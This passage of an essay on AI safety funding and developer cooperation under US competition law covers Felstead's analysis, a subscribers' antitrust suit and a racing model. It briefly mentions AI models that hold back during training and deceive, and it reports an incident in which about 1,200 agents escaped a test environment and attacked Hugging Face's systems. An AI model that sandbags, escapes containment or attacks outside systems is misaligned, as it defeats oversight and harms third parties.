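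By contrast, according to the essay, AI safety funders put an application form on a website and wait. It recommends that they instead find leading researchers in neighbouring fields and offer entire groups the money to change direction. For example, people designing ways to verify agreements about AI rely on a cryptographic theory about cheats who want to avoid getting caught, but there is no public sign that any funder has approached the two cryptographers who developed it. The essay acknowledges that the Alignment Project pays cryptographers, but counts only one grant explicitly for verification.

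The advice about recruiting is good. The Alignment Project's 800 applications don't include people who never thought of applying, and those may be the people needed to work on a missing piece. The wartime comparison is less helpful as an argument for a central plan. Bush worked for a government that would use the result, whereas nobody in AI safety can order a developer to use anything. Even the Manhattan Project did not depend on one technical plan, since it pursued several rival ways of making bomb material.

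BlueDot, a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety work, has called for better coordination across the field and published notes on its attempt to write a plan. After more than 100 hours, its researcher found that even about five major risks led to some 25 scenarios, 125 steps and possibly thousands of measures. Many of the measures conflicted, such as restricting downloadable models and giving more people access to AI. Like many published agendas, the results tended to be long lists of small improvements with no clear order of importance.

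People who write a shared agenda may also benefit from it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), another agenda for a whole field, discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. Several of its recommendations could increase demand for such testing. The recommendations may still be right, since people who do this work know its problems well, but a funder should get a second opinion from someone with no financial stake in them.

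### Too few bets

A successful plan for the whole field could also lead everyone to make the same mistake. The founders of Resolution, who had worked at AISI and the research group Timaeus, argue that safety research at AI companies has already "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution and was AISI's chief scientist, said in an August interview with Tom Reed that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. He thinks these plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

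Resolution hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. It plans to pursue several theoretical approaches at once, with research directors who choose their own problems and staff. Irving and the other founders have an obvious interest in saying that existing research is too narrow. A single organisation is also an odd way to make research more varied, especially as all the directors will report to Irving. The founders recognise this danger and say they will work with other groups. They also admit they may draw scarce experienced researchers away from smaller organisations.

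UK AISI acknowledged that many of the questions in its agenda concerned debate and related methods, and explained that the more detailed parts reflected what its team and collaborators had worked on. A reader who commented on the 2025 post did not expect debate to work, but thought that many of the smaller problems were worth solving anyway. Work on those problems would still be useful if debate fails. For example, a better way to detect an AI that holds back during training would help with almost any training method.

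As a further safeguard, Buhl and colleagues suggest combining a case based on debate with separate arguments, such as those based on tests of behaviour or evidence from inside the model. Suppose a safety case needs four claims, each with an 80% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the whole case has a 41% chance of holding (0.8⁴). With three independent cases of this kind, the chance that at least one holds is 79%. But if all three depend on the same claim, for instance that human judges are usually right, the chance falls to 71%, and adding more cases that rely on that claim could never raise it above 80%. A funder in that position would do better to pay for tests of the human judges than for a fourth case that relies on them.

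## Research cooperation between rival AI developers and competition law

AI developers could avoid some duplicated safety research and notice gaps sooner if they coordinated directly instead of relying on a shared agenda. But competition law limits what they may agree to, because they are rivals. Each also benefits from the others' safety research whether or not it does any itself.

### What developers already share

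Rival AI developers cooperate on research mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By mid-2024 the forum was bringing together its members' experts on biological threats, cyberattacks and model security, and working on safety policies and methods for testing models. One question was whether to measure absolute or marginal risk. Suppose a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Its absolute risk is high, but its marginal risk is low if anyone could find the same explanation with a search engine.

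In March 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses in frontier models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that this arrangement is voluntary and that very little about how it works is public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the members exchange anything important.

OpenAI and Anthropic also worked together directly in 2025, each running its own safety tests on the other's models and publishing the results. They tested only models that were already public, so the tests could not catch problems before release. Developers also publish safety papers, which anyone can read, including rivals outside the Forum.

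### What a finding gives away

Some findings are much easier to share than others, because they reveal little about how a company builds its models:

| What one developer tells another | How it helps | What else the rival may learn |
|---|---|---|
| The methods of a criminal group that misuses chatbots | The rival can block the same group | Very little |
| A prompt that gets around safeguards | The rival can test its own models | Something about how the safeguards work |
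| How AI agents escaped from a test environment | The rival can close the same gap | How the company trains and tests its agents |
| Test results for an unreleased model | The rival gets early warning of a dangerous ability | How good the next model is, and perhaps when it will come out |
| A training method that makes models follow instructions reliably | The rival's models become safer | How to make a better product |

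An incident in July 2026 shows why reports about escaped agents are harder to share. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers would want to know how the agents escaped. They might also want to know why the agents behaved that way, which could mean asking how OpenAI trained the unreleased model that ran most of them.

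The information that companies most want to keep secret can differ from the information that worries competition officials. A training method may be very valuable, but sharing it with a rival usually makes that rival a stronger competitor. Two developers who know each other's release dates can more easily avoid competing, even though the dates have no technical value.

### Four kinds of cooperation

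Felstead's analysis covers only US law, under which agreements "in restraint of trade" are illegal. Courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal without looking into their effects. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Developers that want to cooperate on safety therefore need to avoid the first kind of agreement.

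Suppose Google tells OpenAI that a criminal group is using chatbots to write ransomware. Felstead thinks sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious competition concerns. The risk grows if the companies also exchange release dates or pricing plans.

Anthropic and Google could build a shared test for whether AI agents sabotage research. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress has since extended, would probably cover the project, so a court would apply the rule of reason. But the Act protects only those who make or carry out a contract, so researchers who help each other without one might not qualify.

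Suppose Meta and Microsoft agree to divide research topics, with Meta studying biological misuse and Microsoft studying cyberattacks, and both publish everything. This seems fairly easy to defend, since neither gives up a product. It would be very different if one developer agreed to sell only to businesses and the other only to consumers, which is Felstead's example of dividing a market. A harder case would be a company that left biology research to its rival and also agreed not to build models for biologists. Dividing topics also has a scientific drawback, because if only one team works on each topic, other researchers may miss its mistakes.

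**Agreeing to slow development.** If four developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court could treat this as a limit on output. Felstead examines four versions of a plan, by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, for pausing when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

- A developer that pauses by its own choice has made no agreement and runs little legal risk.
- A contract that obliges several developers to pause carries considerable risk.
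- Developers could each sign up with the same independent auditor. This might help their defence, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- If a law requires the pause, developers that obey it do not break competition law.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He wanted the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the proposal but said that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support that day.

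Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They say the coordination began months earlier, and cite a July statement by employees of several developers about the pressure not to slow down alone.

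The plaintiffs may struggle most to prove that there was an agreement. Four executives publicly supported an idea on the same day, which is suspicious but not a contract. Amodei's request for a waiver could suggest that the companies had not yet agreed on anything, or that they knew an agreement would be legally risky.

The case has not yet settled this. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

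### An exemption or clearer guidance

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That goes well beyond a waiver for certain conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the leading companies from newcomers.

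Other officials were more encouraging about ordinary safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offering to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Woodward also alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. A similar statement could cover incident reports and attacks on AI models, but it would be harder to extend to talks about release dates or the pace of development.

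In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for rules that reduced competition. The question was about slowing down and coordinating releases, so the answers are weaker evidence about joint research.

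One of them also doubted that courts could weigh safety against competition at all, citing a Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence in 1978. The subscribers make much the same argument as the Court when they say, in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". A joint test for dangerous models avoids this problem because the companies can still compete as hard as they like.

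The agencies already had a reason to write new guidance, because in December 2024 they had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. Under the old guidelines, the agencies presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. That presumption would be of little use to frontier developers, since a project that included most of them might leave fewer than three outside it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to explicitly protect AI safety and security work in the new version.

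Developers can also describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department may say that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it would, or decline to answer. Felstead suspects that developers had not tried this because they feared the department would decline to answer, which could leave them less certain than before.

Guidance would probably be enough for most joint research, which Felstead and several of the officials already consider legal. It would not make an agreed slowdown legally safe, because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what the agencies think. Congress could change that, for example with the narrow exception Felstead suggests for temporary pauses that respond to specific dangers and that officials can review.

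### Letting rivals pay

Even if every form of joint research were legal, developers would have a reason to leave it to others. Suppose five developers can each put $10 million into a shared safety project, and each contribution saves each of the five $4 million. If everyone pays, each spends $10 million and saves $20 million. But a developer that refuses while the other four pay saves $16 million and spends nothing. Its own contribution would cost $10 million and save it only $4 million, so whatever the others do, it is better off refusing. If all five reason this way, the project gets no money and saves them nothing.

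A contract can solve this if the project goes ahead only when all five pay. A developer that refuses then gets nothing instead of $16 million. Such a contract is easier to write for money than for effort, since a developer could pay its share and still keep its best researchers on its own products.

SEMATECH tried to stop chipmakers from benefiting without paying by giving members early access to new machines. This would work poorly for AI safety, because a developer without a method for detecting dishonest models is more likely to release a dishonest model, and the project's members may suffer from any resulting accident or public reaction. Once a developer has paid for a safety method, it often has good reason to give it away, unless the method also makes its products more attractive. Free-riding mainly discourages developers from doing enough of this research, while secrecy may keep them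 from sharing the results.

### Slowing down without an agreement

Rivals may also slow down because each expects the other to respond to what it does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to improve their AI while safety advances at a fixed rate. When the better AI gets ahead of safety, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. Because the rate of safety progress is fixed, the model cannot explain who pays for safety research, but it helps explain when firms would give safety time to catch up.

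In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Suppose a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety advances at half that speed. Each firm's profits then grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both slow to the pace of safety. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, and the firms cannot sustain a slowdown if the risk of disaster is below 5% a year.

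If the risk is between 5% and 10%, the firms may either race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 10%, a firm that is level with safety gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so constant racing is no longer stable. This assumes that the firms care only about profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, a slowdown would be easier to sustain.

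If safety research advanced faster, at 80% of full speed, the two risk thresholds would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. A risk of 4.5% a year, previously too low to sustain a slowdown, would then be enough to rule out constant racing. So if free-riding holds back safety research, it may also make developers less willing to slow down.

Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. Suppose a firm can hide a new model for six months. If its rival is developing at half speed so that safety work can keep up, the firm can race ahead and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded outside evaluator such as METR could shorten or remove the delay in detection by tracking a company's internal progress. Real developers face more than one rival, some of them in China, so monitoring would have to cover many more companies than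 the theoretical model includes.

This kind of restraint may also be legally safer than a contract, because American courts do not treat rivals as having made an agreement just because they react to each other. But developers that sent each other regular reports on their unreleased models would be exchanging the sort of information that worries competition officials. An independent evaluator that published its findings would probably carry less risk.
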